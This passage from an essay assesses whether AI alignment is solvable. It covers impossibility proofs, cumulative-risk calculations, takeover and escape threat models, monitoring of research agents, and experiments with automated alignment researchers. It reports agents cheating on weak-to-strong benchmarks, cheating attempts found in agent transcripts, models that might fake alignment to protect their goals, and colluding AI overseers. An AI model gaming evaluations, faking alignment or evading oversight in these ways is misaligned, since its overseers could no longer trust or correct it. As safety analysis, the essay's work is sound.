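*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest use of such results, claiming five separate mathematical proofs that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. It introduces them with a paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task. But to teach a model the rules of safety, they would need examples covering every rule in every context, and they could only produce those if they already knew all the rules.

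Language models learned to write grammatical English from examples, although nobody has ever written down all the rules of English. By the paradox's reasoning, they should not have been able to. They still make occasional mistakes, so the paradox may be a fair argument that perfect safety is unachievable, but it is a weak argument that a low rate of failure is.

One of the five proofs concerns verifying that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is safe. For any logical formula, one can build a policy that does harm on exactly those inputs that make the formula false. That policy is safe only if the formula is true for every input. A fast method for verifying safety would therefore also quickly recognise formulas that are always true, a problem about as hard as satisfiability. The proof applies to exact safety, in the worst case, and to policies built from difficult formulas.

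Yao claims that the result still holds when people tolerate a small rate of error, but the theorem requires the tolerated rate to be below the smallest non-zero rate the system could have. A system with an error rate that low makes no errors at all. If a policy has n yes-or-no inputs, with all combinations equally likely, the smallest possible non-zero rate is one in 2ⁿ, which is about one in a billion for 30 inputs and one in 10³⁰ for 100. The hard region therefore shrinks as systems grow, contrary to Yao's argument that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within it for any sufficiently complex system. By the rule from the previous section, about three billion tests without a failure would establish a rate of one in a billion for a system of any size, provided the tests resemble real use.

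Another of Yao's proofs is meant to show that safe policies have "measure zero", so that training will practically never find one, but Yao's own simulation suggests otherwise. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 0.372% had less than a 1% probability of a hazard. A more general reason to doubt the result is that if a network's outputs all lie well inside the safe range for a limited set of inputs, a slight change to its weights leaves them there. All sufficiently similar networks are therefore safe too, which gives the set of safe networks a measure greater than zero.

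### The cost of reaching agreement

Alignment with several people's wishes requires communication, and Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some of them human and some AI, discuss M objectives. Each agent estimates how well things will turn out on each objective, using a scale from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages and revise their estimates until any two of them differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, every possible method of communication needs on the order of

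M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The number is often small. Suppose three people and two AI systems discuss ten objectives and want their estimates to agree to within 0.01. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so the formula gives 10 × 25 × 6.6, or roughly 1,660 bits. That is about 200 characters of text, although the formula leaves out a constant factor. The bound becomes impractically large only when the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list, for which corrigibility is one candidate.

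The number of possible situations, D, is a bigger obstacle. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ situations, or about 10³⁰. For a broad class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the minimum amount of communication grows in proportion to D. If agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with D, because their disagreement may concern an event so rare that the samples almost never include it. Unlike Yao's verification theorem, these results allow for approximate agreement. But they apply to worst-case objectives and beliefs, and Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering them all equally.

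Nayebi's most dramatic figure, a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, is an upper limit on how long one particular method takes, and faster methods may exist. It applies to two agents with limited computing power that start from the same beliefs, discuss a single objective and settle for very loose agreement, with ε and δ both at one half. For two agents with unlimited computing power, the lower bound in the same case is about four bits, again up to a constant.

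Agreement also falls short of alignment. An AI system could agree with people about what they want and then do something else.

### Worst cases that somebody plants

Yao responds to the distinction between worst and typical cases by arguing that a highly capable AI system with the wrong aims would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. Yao contrasts this with Quicksort, a sorting method that programmers use even though it is slow in the worst case, because they almost never meet that case.

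This is a good reason not to rely on random testing. But the argument assumes that the system is already misaligned. Also, if finding a harmful input is as hard as breaking a cipher, even a very capable system may fail to find one, just as its developers may.

The exception is an input that somebody has planted, because that person can know what it is. Yao describes a policy that does harm only when it receives a secret key, which no feasible inspection would reveal. Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues (2026), whose work Großmann summarises, proved a related result about filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. They constructed language models for which no filter running in a reasonable time can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identified settings in which filtering the outputs is intractable.

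This result is stronger than the others in one respect, because a filter that cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart does not provide even approximate safety against them. It also poses a problem for the guarantee from Melo and colleagues, which depends on a judge outside the model, because a good judge may take too long to run. But Ball and colleagues proved only that such models exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Filters may work well on most models, but developers cannot count on a filter to make up for a model's own lack of judgement.

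### Does a guarantee have to cover the worst case?

Großmann uses many of these results to support the second claim in his critique, that alignment is not solvable even once people have agreed on a target. He finds that developers cannot get a general guarantee by verifying a finished system, monitoring it in use or training it well. The limits on verification and monitoring are largely those described above. For training, he cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that optimizing a proxy for what people want can give them less of what they actually want, unless strong conditions hold.

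He adds that useful and harmful abilities overlap. Suppose a user asks a model to build a secure chat application and forbids it to attack any software. The model recognises an unknown flaw in a popular encryption library and avoids it with an unusual workaround. It attacks nothing, but the workaround may show an attentive reader where the flaw is. Großmann also cites Mattsson and colleagues (2026), who showed in a game-theoretic model that if an AI cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second. This result does not depend on a contrived program, and better engineering cannot avoid it while the two groups look alike. But librarians and chemistry teachers have always faced the same problem. The overlap limits how helpful a safe system can be, but people can still stop or correct a system that shares too much.

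Großmann defends his use of worst-case results by arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as ordinary ones. He is right about what a guarantee means. If engineers guarantee that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes, it has to do so even in the worst weather it is ever exposed to.

But the engineers do not have to give the same guarantee for the worst bridge that anyone could build. Likewise, a guarantee for an AI system must cover the worst input to that system. Most of these proofs instead depend on choosing the worst system, such as HaltHarm or a policy built from a difficult formula. They rule out a method that could certify every system, but not a guarantee for a system that developers chose partly because they could check it. Even Yao allows for systems that are safe by construction.

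So "not solvable" overstates what Großmann's sources prove. His more careful statement, that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, may well be true of today's large models, which no one knows how to verify. But none of these theorems settles whether it must be true of every capable system. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that checkable systems would be too limited to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because that work requires a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input. Engineers have verified programs written in such languages, so the language is not the obstacle. The input is a more serious problem, because any proof of safety would then depend on an accurate model of the world, as the guarantees of Guaranteed Safe AI do.

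## Whether control has to hold without failure, for ever

Yampolskiy also argues that even if developers built a capable system, checked it and found it safe, people would eventually lose control of it. He reasons that control of a superintelligence has to last for ever, and that nothing people make works for ever. This argument doesn't depend on contrived programs, so the limits of the theorems don't refute it.

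### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy compares permanent safety with perpetual motion. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, contains a full version of the argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break this interview and many others into premises. In slightly simplified form, Yampolskiy's are:

1. Perpetual motion is impossible, and controlling a superintelligence permanently would take a "perpetual safety machine".
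2. AI systems keep changing. They improve, learn, eventually modify themselves, and deal with hostile people.
3. No complex software has ever stayed free of faults indefinitely.
4. Verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites its own code can escape it, for instance by storing some of the code elsewhere.
5. An existential failure allows no second try.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. He never states the third premise outright, but his argument depends on it and few engineers would dispute it. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said some colleagues reply that everyone already knows no software is safe.

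The first premise is weaker than it sounds. A machine that does work without fuel would violate conservation of energy as soon as it ran, but no known law requires AI systems to fail at some minimum rate. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people may do a good job with several more generations of models.

Fridman objected that making a model do something unintended is very different from making it kill billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with the system's capability, so present failures are small only because present systems are weak. That is a good reason to expect the worst failures to get worse, but a superintelligence could still make minor errors, such as misspelling a name.

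### What the sums show

If each use of a system fails with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that n uses all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of failure per use is one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is about 63%. Yampolskiy's example is a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ in total. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the failure rate would have to be below about three in 10²¹ decisions. No test could establish a rate that low, but people would need it only if any single bad decision could be fatal.

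The formula works for years as well. A constant 1% yearly risk of catastrophe gives about 63% over a century, and the total approaches certainty as the centuries pass. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), used this reasoning to argue that nuclear deterrence was bound to fail. He compared it to Russian roulette, in which a player who never stops is sure to die. He added that it makes no difference if the probability varies with time, but it can make all the difference:

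| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Total over 100 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 18% | 18% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a fifth every year | 5% | 5% |
| 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 5% | 100% |

As long as no single year's risk is 100%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever is above zero if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number. Yearly risks of 1% for ten years, 0.5% for the next ten, 0.25% for the ten after that and so on add up to 20%, which gives the 18% total chance of catastrophe. The first decade accounts for more than half of that. If the risk fell smoothly instead of in ten-year steps, the total chance would be about 14%. The case in which the risk falls by a fifth every year comes from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen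 bomb. Joseph Nye quoted it in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), in reply to arguments like Hellman's.

In the last case the risk falls towards zero, but too slowly for the sum to stay finite, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Yet the cumulative probability of catastrophe would take around 10³⁰ years to reach even 50%. Proving that something is inevitable may therefore do little to show whether anyone should worry about it. A rising risk is more alarming. If it starts at 1% and doubles every ten years, the cumulative probability passes 50% within three decades.

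Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, but the same calculation applies to a ban as to control. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks the ban, the chance that it fails within a century is 63%. Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, recognised the same problem with nuclear disarmament, because people would still know how to build weapons after scrapping them all. A ban may still be safer than trying to control a superintelligence, but only if its yearly risk of failure is lower or falls faster.

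### Failures that allow a second try

The yearly risk in these calculations is the risk of a failure from which people cannot recover. If a system fails about once a year and one failure in a thousand is irrecoverable, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If every failure were irrecoverable, the risk would be a thousand times higher and people could never learn from a failure. Yampolskiy contrasts AI, which could destroy an irreplaceable humanity, with ordinary computer security, where the victim of a hack gets a new password and credit card.

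Whether people can recover from a failure of control depends on how much power the AI has when it happens. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), puts the dangerous threshold at a "decisive strategic advantage", where an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People can catch a takeover attempt by an AI below that threshold and learn from what they find, but once an AI is above it, they depend on the AI not wanting to try. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake.

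The key question is how much such practice would teach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that alignment gets only one critical try, returned to the subject in 2026 with *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In the discussion that followed, his defenders said he had never denied that people can learn from earlier failures. He doubts that they can learn enough. One of his examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany after the First World War. French planners had plenty of experience of war, but war had changed, and when the defence failed the country fell. Paul Christiano expects trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment. The two positions are compatible until someone measures how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Historical analogies cannot settle that.

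Koçak and colleagues found a similar source of disagreement when they compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI, but they differ on how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures following each breakthrough and no one keeping a decisive lead.

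Yampolskiy says nobody has ever made a safe human, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. Society copes because people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain an individual. He doesn't expect this to work against a system a million times smarter than people. His comparison suggests that recovering from a failure of control requires a rough balance of power. Carlsmith thinks people should try to preserve this balance by ensuring that no single AI could ever overpower the rest of the world, though he warns that an AI that copied or improved itself fast enough could upset the balance.

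Recovery also has to be quick. Carlsmith imagines one AI agent escaping from its developer and another escaping elsewhere, without coordinating. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are a few days apart, people may be overwhelmed. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, twice a year on average. The chance that another begins before people have recovered from the last is about 15% if recovery takes a month and about 86% if it takes a year.

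### What could make the risk fall

Better overseers could lower the risk, and some of them might be AI systems. Yampolskiy sees a catch-22, because people would need a system already proved safe to verify a new one of equal or greater complexity. This overstates the difficulty for formal proofs. A proof may be very hard to find, but a short program can check each step, so the checker can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof. The catch-22 is more convincing for properties that nobody can define exactly, such as whether a plan is wise.

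AI overseers can also fail together with the systems they watch. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that safety researchers increasingly rely on defence in depth, layering several safeguards because every alignment technique may fail under some conditions. An overseer trained in the same way as its successor may have the same blind spots. Carlsmith adds that if people need several powerful agents to restrain one, those agents might be able to take over by cooperating. He suggests denying them private communication, but doubts this would work for highly superintelligent agents.

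When each system helps to build the next, the same calculation applies to generations instead of years. If each handover has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of a hundred handovers does so is 63%. If the chance starts at 1% but falls by a fifth with each generation, the total never exceeds about 5%. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, once wrote that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". The perpetual-motion argument shows only that the risk at each step is above zero, which is compatible with a small total.

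Institutions can lower the risk too. Nye argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Unlike a coin toss, the risk in one year depends on what happened in the years before. *What is existential security* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that a constant effort can produce a falling risk, because institutions that investigate dangers, and a better understanding of those dangers, remain useful for many years. In Ord's example, if the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth every century, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

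But institutions do not always act on what they know. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, at least two people had described in classified reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. The authorities thought the fix too expensive and told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control system did not display the figure they needed to do so.

### What could make it rise

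Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough when people use AI on a large scale, because rare failures (tail risks) then dominate. He gives three reasons. A tiny failure rate still produces many failures over millions of uses. A system that copies itself can spread one failure to many others. Competition may also favour systems that perform well or persist at the expense of alignment, and experiments with self-evolving agents suggest that this tendency can spread as the agents adapt.

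The first reason applies to any widely used product, and by itself only means that the failure rate has to fall as use grows. If the rate per task halves every year while the number of tasks triples, failures still rise by half every year. Replication and competition are more worrying because they can increase the number of uses or the failure rate without anyone deciding to. They could also make a recoverable failure irrecoverable.

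Copies of one model may share its flaws, so their failures may not be independent. If each of a billion uses has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63% if the uses fail independently, but only one in a billion if they all succeed or fail together. However, a shared failure would happen everywhere at once, when recovery is hardest.

Self-modification could raise the risk. Engineers can verify fixed code once, but a system that rewrites itself may lose the properties they verified. Even without self-modification, developers replace their models every few months, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, and recommends monitoring AI's effects continuously rather than relying on a single certification. This would help with failures that build up slowly, but Yampolskiy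 worries about a system so capable that it escapes during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it. He thinks confinement makes such a system safer for a while, which gives people more time. Judging by the calculations, that time is worth having if people use it to reduce the risk.

### Why flying got safer

Commercial aviation shows that a failure rate can keep falling for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). Barnett credits extensive training, the work of regulators and accident investigators, and technology such as collision avoidance systems.

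Aviation has never come near Yampolskiy's standard. At the latest rate, about 73 people die per billion boardings. People accept this because each crash leaves the rest of the world intact, and investigators can find out what went wrong and get it fixed, whereas a fatal loss of control over AI would leave nobody to investigate. Aircraft also don't copy themselves, redesign themselves or look for gaps in their safety systems, and their designs change slowly enough that experience with one model is useful for the next.

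Air safety also varies by country. In 2018–2022, the countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those with the best. An airline's poor safety mostly endangers its own passengers, but a superintelligence that escaped from the most careless developer could endanger everyone, so that developer's safety record would matter more than the average.

Engineers can still learn about a catastrophe before it happens by studying near misses, which are more informative than a long run without disaster. Such a run is weak evidence on its own. Hellman likened the first sixty-six years of nuclear deterrence to sixty-six coin tosses that all came up tails. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 4.5%. A talk from Columbia University's K1 Project (2016) gives Concorde as an example of near misses. Its tyres had failed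 repeatedly before its fatal crash, and more than a tenth of those failures caused fuel leaks, though none had caused a fire. The speaker suspected that a full analysis would have found the aircraft too risky compared with normal airliners.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 can serve as near misses of this kind, and people can study them because nobody permanently lost control. But the method counts only the near misses that people notice. Yampolskiy said that one of the break-ins took months to detect, and that he worries most about what AI systems may have done that nobody has found.

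## The argument that alignment is solvable if AI does the research

If the risk of losing control has to keep falling as AI improves, somebody has to keep producing better safety research, and people may be too slow. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, expects AI systems to do most of it. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he accepts that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, but argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His argument runs roughly as follows:

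1. People don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to build an automated alignment researcher, meaning an AI system that does alignment research about as well as human experts, and that they can trust to do it well.
2. People can check this system's work, because it is no more capable than they are and alignment research is their own field.
3. Current models are close to this level, and fairly simple training has made them much better aligned.
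4. Small improvements will cover the remaining distance, so developers can improve their safeguards along the way.
5. If humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, the automated researcher could too.

The last premise depends on humans being able to solve alignment, and Leike gives no separate argument that they could. If Yampolskiy is right that they couldn't, the automated researcher will fail too. The premise also leaves out time. A problem that human experts could solve in fifty years is solvable, but that helps only if many copies of the automated researcher can solve it much faster. Extra copies can't speed up all of the work, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

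The idea of building an AI researcher first is still valuable, because it replaces a problem nobody can practise on with one where people can see their progress. But it requires trusting a chain of handovers, in which each system aligns a more capable successor. As the previous section's calculations showed, the total risk stays small only if the risk at each handover keeps falling.

### Whether people can check the work

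Checking a formal proof is far easier than finding one, but most research isn't like that. Suppose an automated researcher reports that a new training method makes models honest. A person can read the code and rerun the experiment, and AI systems are already good at this. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic notes that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

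But repeating an experiment only shows whether its results can be reproduced. Someone also has to judge whether the test measured honesty and whether the method will work on a more capable model. That may take as much expertise as designing the experiment.

Leike's premise seems right for any single piece of work by a system of human ability. The amount of work is a bigger problem. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These monitors look for dangerous actions, not bad research, but checking research is difficult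 for the same reason, because people could read almost any piece of the agents' work but have time to read very little of it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since agents leave fuller records than employees do and free up human time for checking. Automation could also widen the gap, because people who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it.

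### How a weak supervisor can train a strong model

Researchers have two main ideas for supervising work that people can't judge unaided. In scalable oversight, they try to improve the supervision, usually with help from AI. For example, developers can train a strong model to write critiques that help a weaker judge notice mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalisation, they accept that the supervision is flawed and try to train a model that does better than its supervisor. This can work because the strong model may already have learned a lot about the task. It may learn the rule behind the correct judgements if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, but if the supervisor always picks the longer answer, the model may just learn to do the same.

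The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap described in the background section. Let W be the weak model's score, C the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers, and S its score when it trains on the weak model's judgements. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose the weak model picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's judgements, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A score of 60% would give a PGR of 0, and 57% would give −0.1. With a PGR of 0.5, the strong model in this example still makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time. The measure is also unstable when the gap is small. If the weak model scores 80% and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 84%, a change of one percentage point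 in the score of the strong model trained on weak judgements changes the PGR by 0.25.

A greater limitation is that calculating C requires the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence would lack in the cases that matter most. PGR therefore measures success in experiments where a weak model stands in for the human supervisors, and can't show whether a method will work on a superintelligence.

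### What models have done as alignment researchers

During 2025, Claude took over much of the routine work in alignment research at Anthropic. According to Leike, people wrote most of the research code at the start of the year, and Claude wrote almost all of it by the end. Claude also ran standard evaluations, read most of the transcripts and audited other models for misbehaviour. Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet onwards passed the team's research brainstorming interview.

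This help was useful but not yet transformative. In an informal poll around November 2025, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would give up, they thought the tools made the remaining staff roughly 11% to 33% more productive, because a team that loses a quarter of its people needs about a third more output from each of the others to get the same work done.

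In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the whole research problem of raising the PGR on predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. The strong model had 4 billion weights and the weak one half a billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel in isolated workspaces, sharing a forum, a code store and a server that scored each attempt. After five days (800 agent-hours), they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

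This is a remarkable result, on a task that suits automation unusually well because a single number measures success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports how the methods performed on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code. The next best scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they applied the idea badly, but the agents may also have mostly found quirks of two small models.

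The agents also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to a maths problem, because that answer was usually correct. On the coding task, an agent realised that it could run each program to see whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit answers made little difference unless the limit was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

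A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and privacy violations. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again. They aimed to close as much of the gap to a perfect score as possible, averaged across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%, and making no progress on even one benchmark gives zero.

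The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. A separate check rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general tasks.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that the humans attempted. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. But the 20% is the average of the human proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best of them. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best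 of that many favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. The price difference is harder to dispute, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher about $150.

The closest test so far of Leike's plan had a weaker model align a stronger one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had tried more than 50 solutions and found one that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. So a model can do a large part of the alignment work on a more capable successor, at least for faults that existing tests detect. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which developers would use next to make the model more capable.

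### Tasks without clear answers

All these experiments gave the agents a score to improve, but much of alignment research has no such score. Leike says his own team spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which are difficult and have no clear right answer, and made little progress. This matters because alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. The team doesn't know why it made so little progress. Its best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers, so techniques that rely on reasoning have nothing to improve.

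Leike replies that researchers already have metrics for parts of the field, such as PGR for weak supervision and automated audits for finished models. For other parts, they could write a rubric, let models optimise for it, and revise it whenever the models learn to exploit it. Models that are poor at judging which ideas are promising could try many and discard the failures. Even if judgement is never automated, he argues, researchers would still gain a lot from automating the engineering, because judgement takes up very little of their time.

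That last reply is mistaken because the time a task takes doesn't determine its importance. Choosing a research question may take an afternoon, but a bad choice can waste a year. But there is some evidence that models are getting better at such choices. In a comparison of proposed next steps in research sessions, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news.

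Trying many ideas and keeping the best also requires a good way to tell which is best. Anthropic itself concludes that once agents can easily generate and test ideas, the bottleneck becomes designing evaluations that people can trust. Models were still poor at designing evaluations in METR's November tests, which is an obstacle to full automation. Until they improve, people will have to do this work.

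Anthropic's proposed solution is for agents to find a weak-to-strong method that works in every domain, which developers could then use to train models on fuzzy tasks from imperfect human judgements. The agents can look for the method on tasks with clear answers, so the plan isn't circular. But the method must then work on tasks without clear answers, and the failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that this step may be difficult.

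### Many copies with the same blind spots

A comment under Leike's essay argues that if one model, or a few similar ones, did most alignment research, the whole field could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. This could happen even if the models had excellent judgement on average, because science corrects itself largely through different people making different mistakes and criticising each other.

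Extra reviewers help little if they are copies of the same model and miss the same flaws, just as layered safeguards help little if they all fail together. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes but not an error that every copy makes.

The experiments give some reason for concern. When Wen and colleagues didn't assign the agents different starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. To look for cheating, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from agents running on the same model, and it found attempts in 39. The company thinks it caught most of them because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may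 not.

Assigning different directions fixed the lack of variety in April, and reviewers built by another company would probably have somewhat different blind spots. The best protection is a test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a benchmark hidden from all the agents, which can expose a bad method even if every copy rates it highly. Correlated errors are most dangerous in work that has no such test. The commenter argues that this work can't be separated from the rest. Even a well-defined coding task involves dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which odd result to mention, and there are too many for anyone to check them all.

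### Hubinger's case that the hard parts lie ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but worries about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty. If developers only need to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far counts against this.

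Hubinger's reason is that both views predict success with present models. One long-standing worry is how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors, but people can still understand what current models do by reading their output. Another is whether models behave well for the right reasons, so that they will also behave well where nobody can check. Researchers have seen models fail at this, but only in ways that were easy to find, because the models wrote down their bad reasons and researchers could expose them with invented scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide bad reasons better.

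In early 2024 he put rough probabilities on three ways training could lead to catastrophe. He gave 5–10% to a model becoming misaligned just from learning to predict text, and has since cut this to 1–5% because scaling up pre-training has not produced such models. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character that the model picked up in pre-training, and 20–25% to reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company.

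That last worry arises because an AI that runs a business does better with more money and influence, so training rewards it for acquiring them. Enough of this training may produce an agent that consistently pursues its own long-term goals. Such an agent has a reason to appear aligned, since its developers would otherwise change its goals. Once it always appears aligned, its behaviour scores well whatever its goals are, and training no longer corrects them. Hubinger wrote that developers had barely begun to train models this way. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so developers have probably moved closer to this kind of training.

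Leike agrees that supervising superhuman systems is an unsolved problem. He and Hubinger differ mainly on whether an automated researcher will arrive before the hard problems do. Leike's plan needs the researcher to come first, but research involves pursuing goals that take months to reach. Training a model to be very good at it could be the kind of training that worries Hubinger. If so, people would have to solve a hard part of alignment before they could trust the system meant to solve it.

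Hubinger nevertheless calls automating alignment research a very good plan. He also wants people to keep working on the hard problems, partly because they can't judge an automated researcher's work on problems they have never studied, and partly because a race might leave the AI too little time. One of his proposals is to deliberately build models with a known flaw of the kind he expects to arise later, then practise finding and fixing it. This would give researchers some experience of the hard problems in advance, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

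Other researchers are also divided. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and that David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but much of it would start to break down with very superhuman models.

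### Capability research speeds up too

The systems that automate alignment research also automate capability research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

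The growth is striking, though the exact figures are uncertain. Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky.

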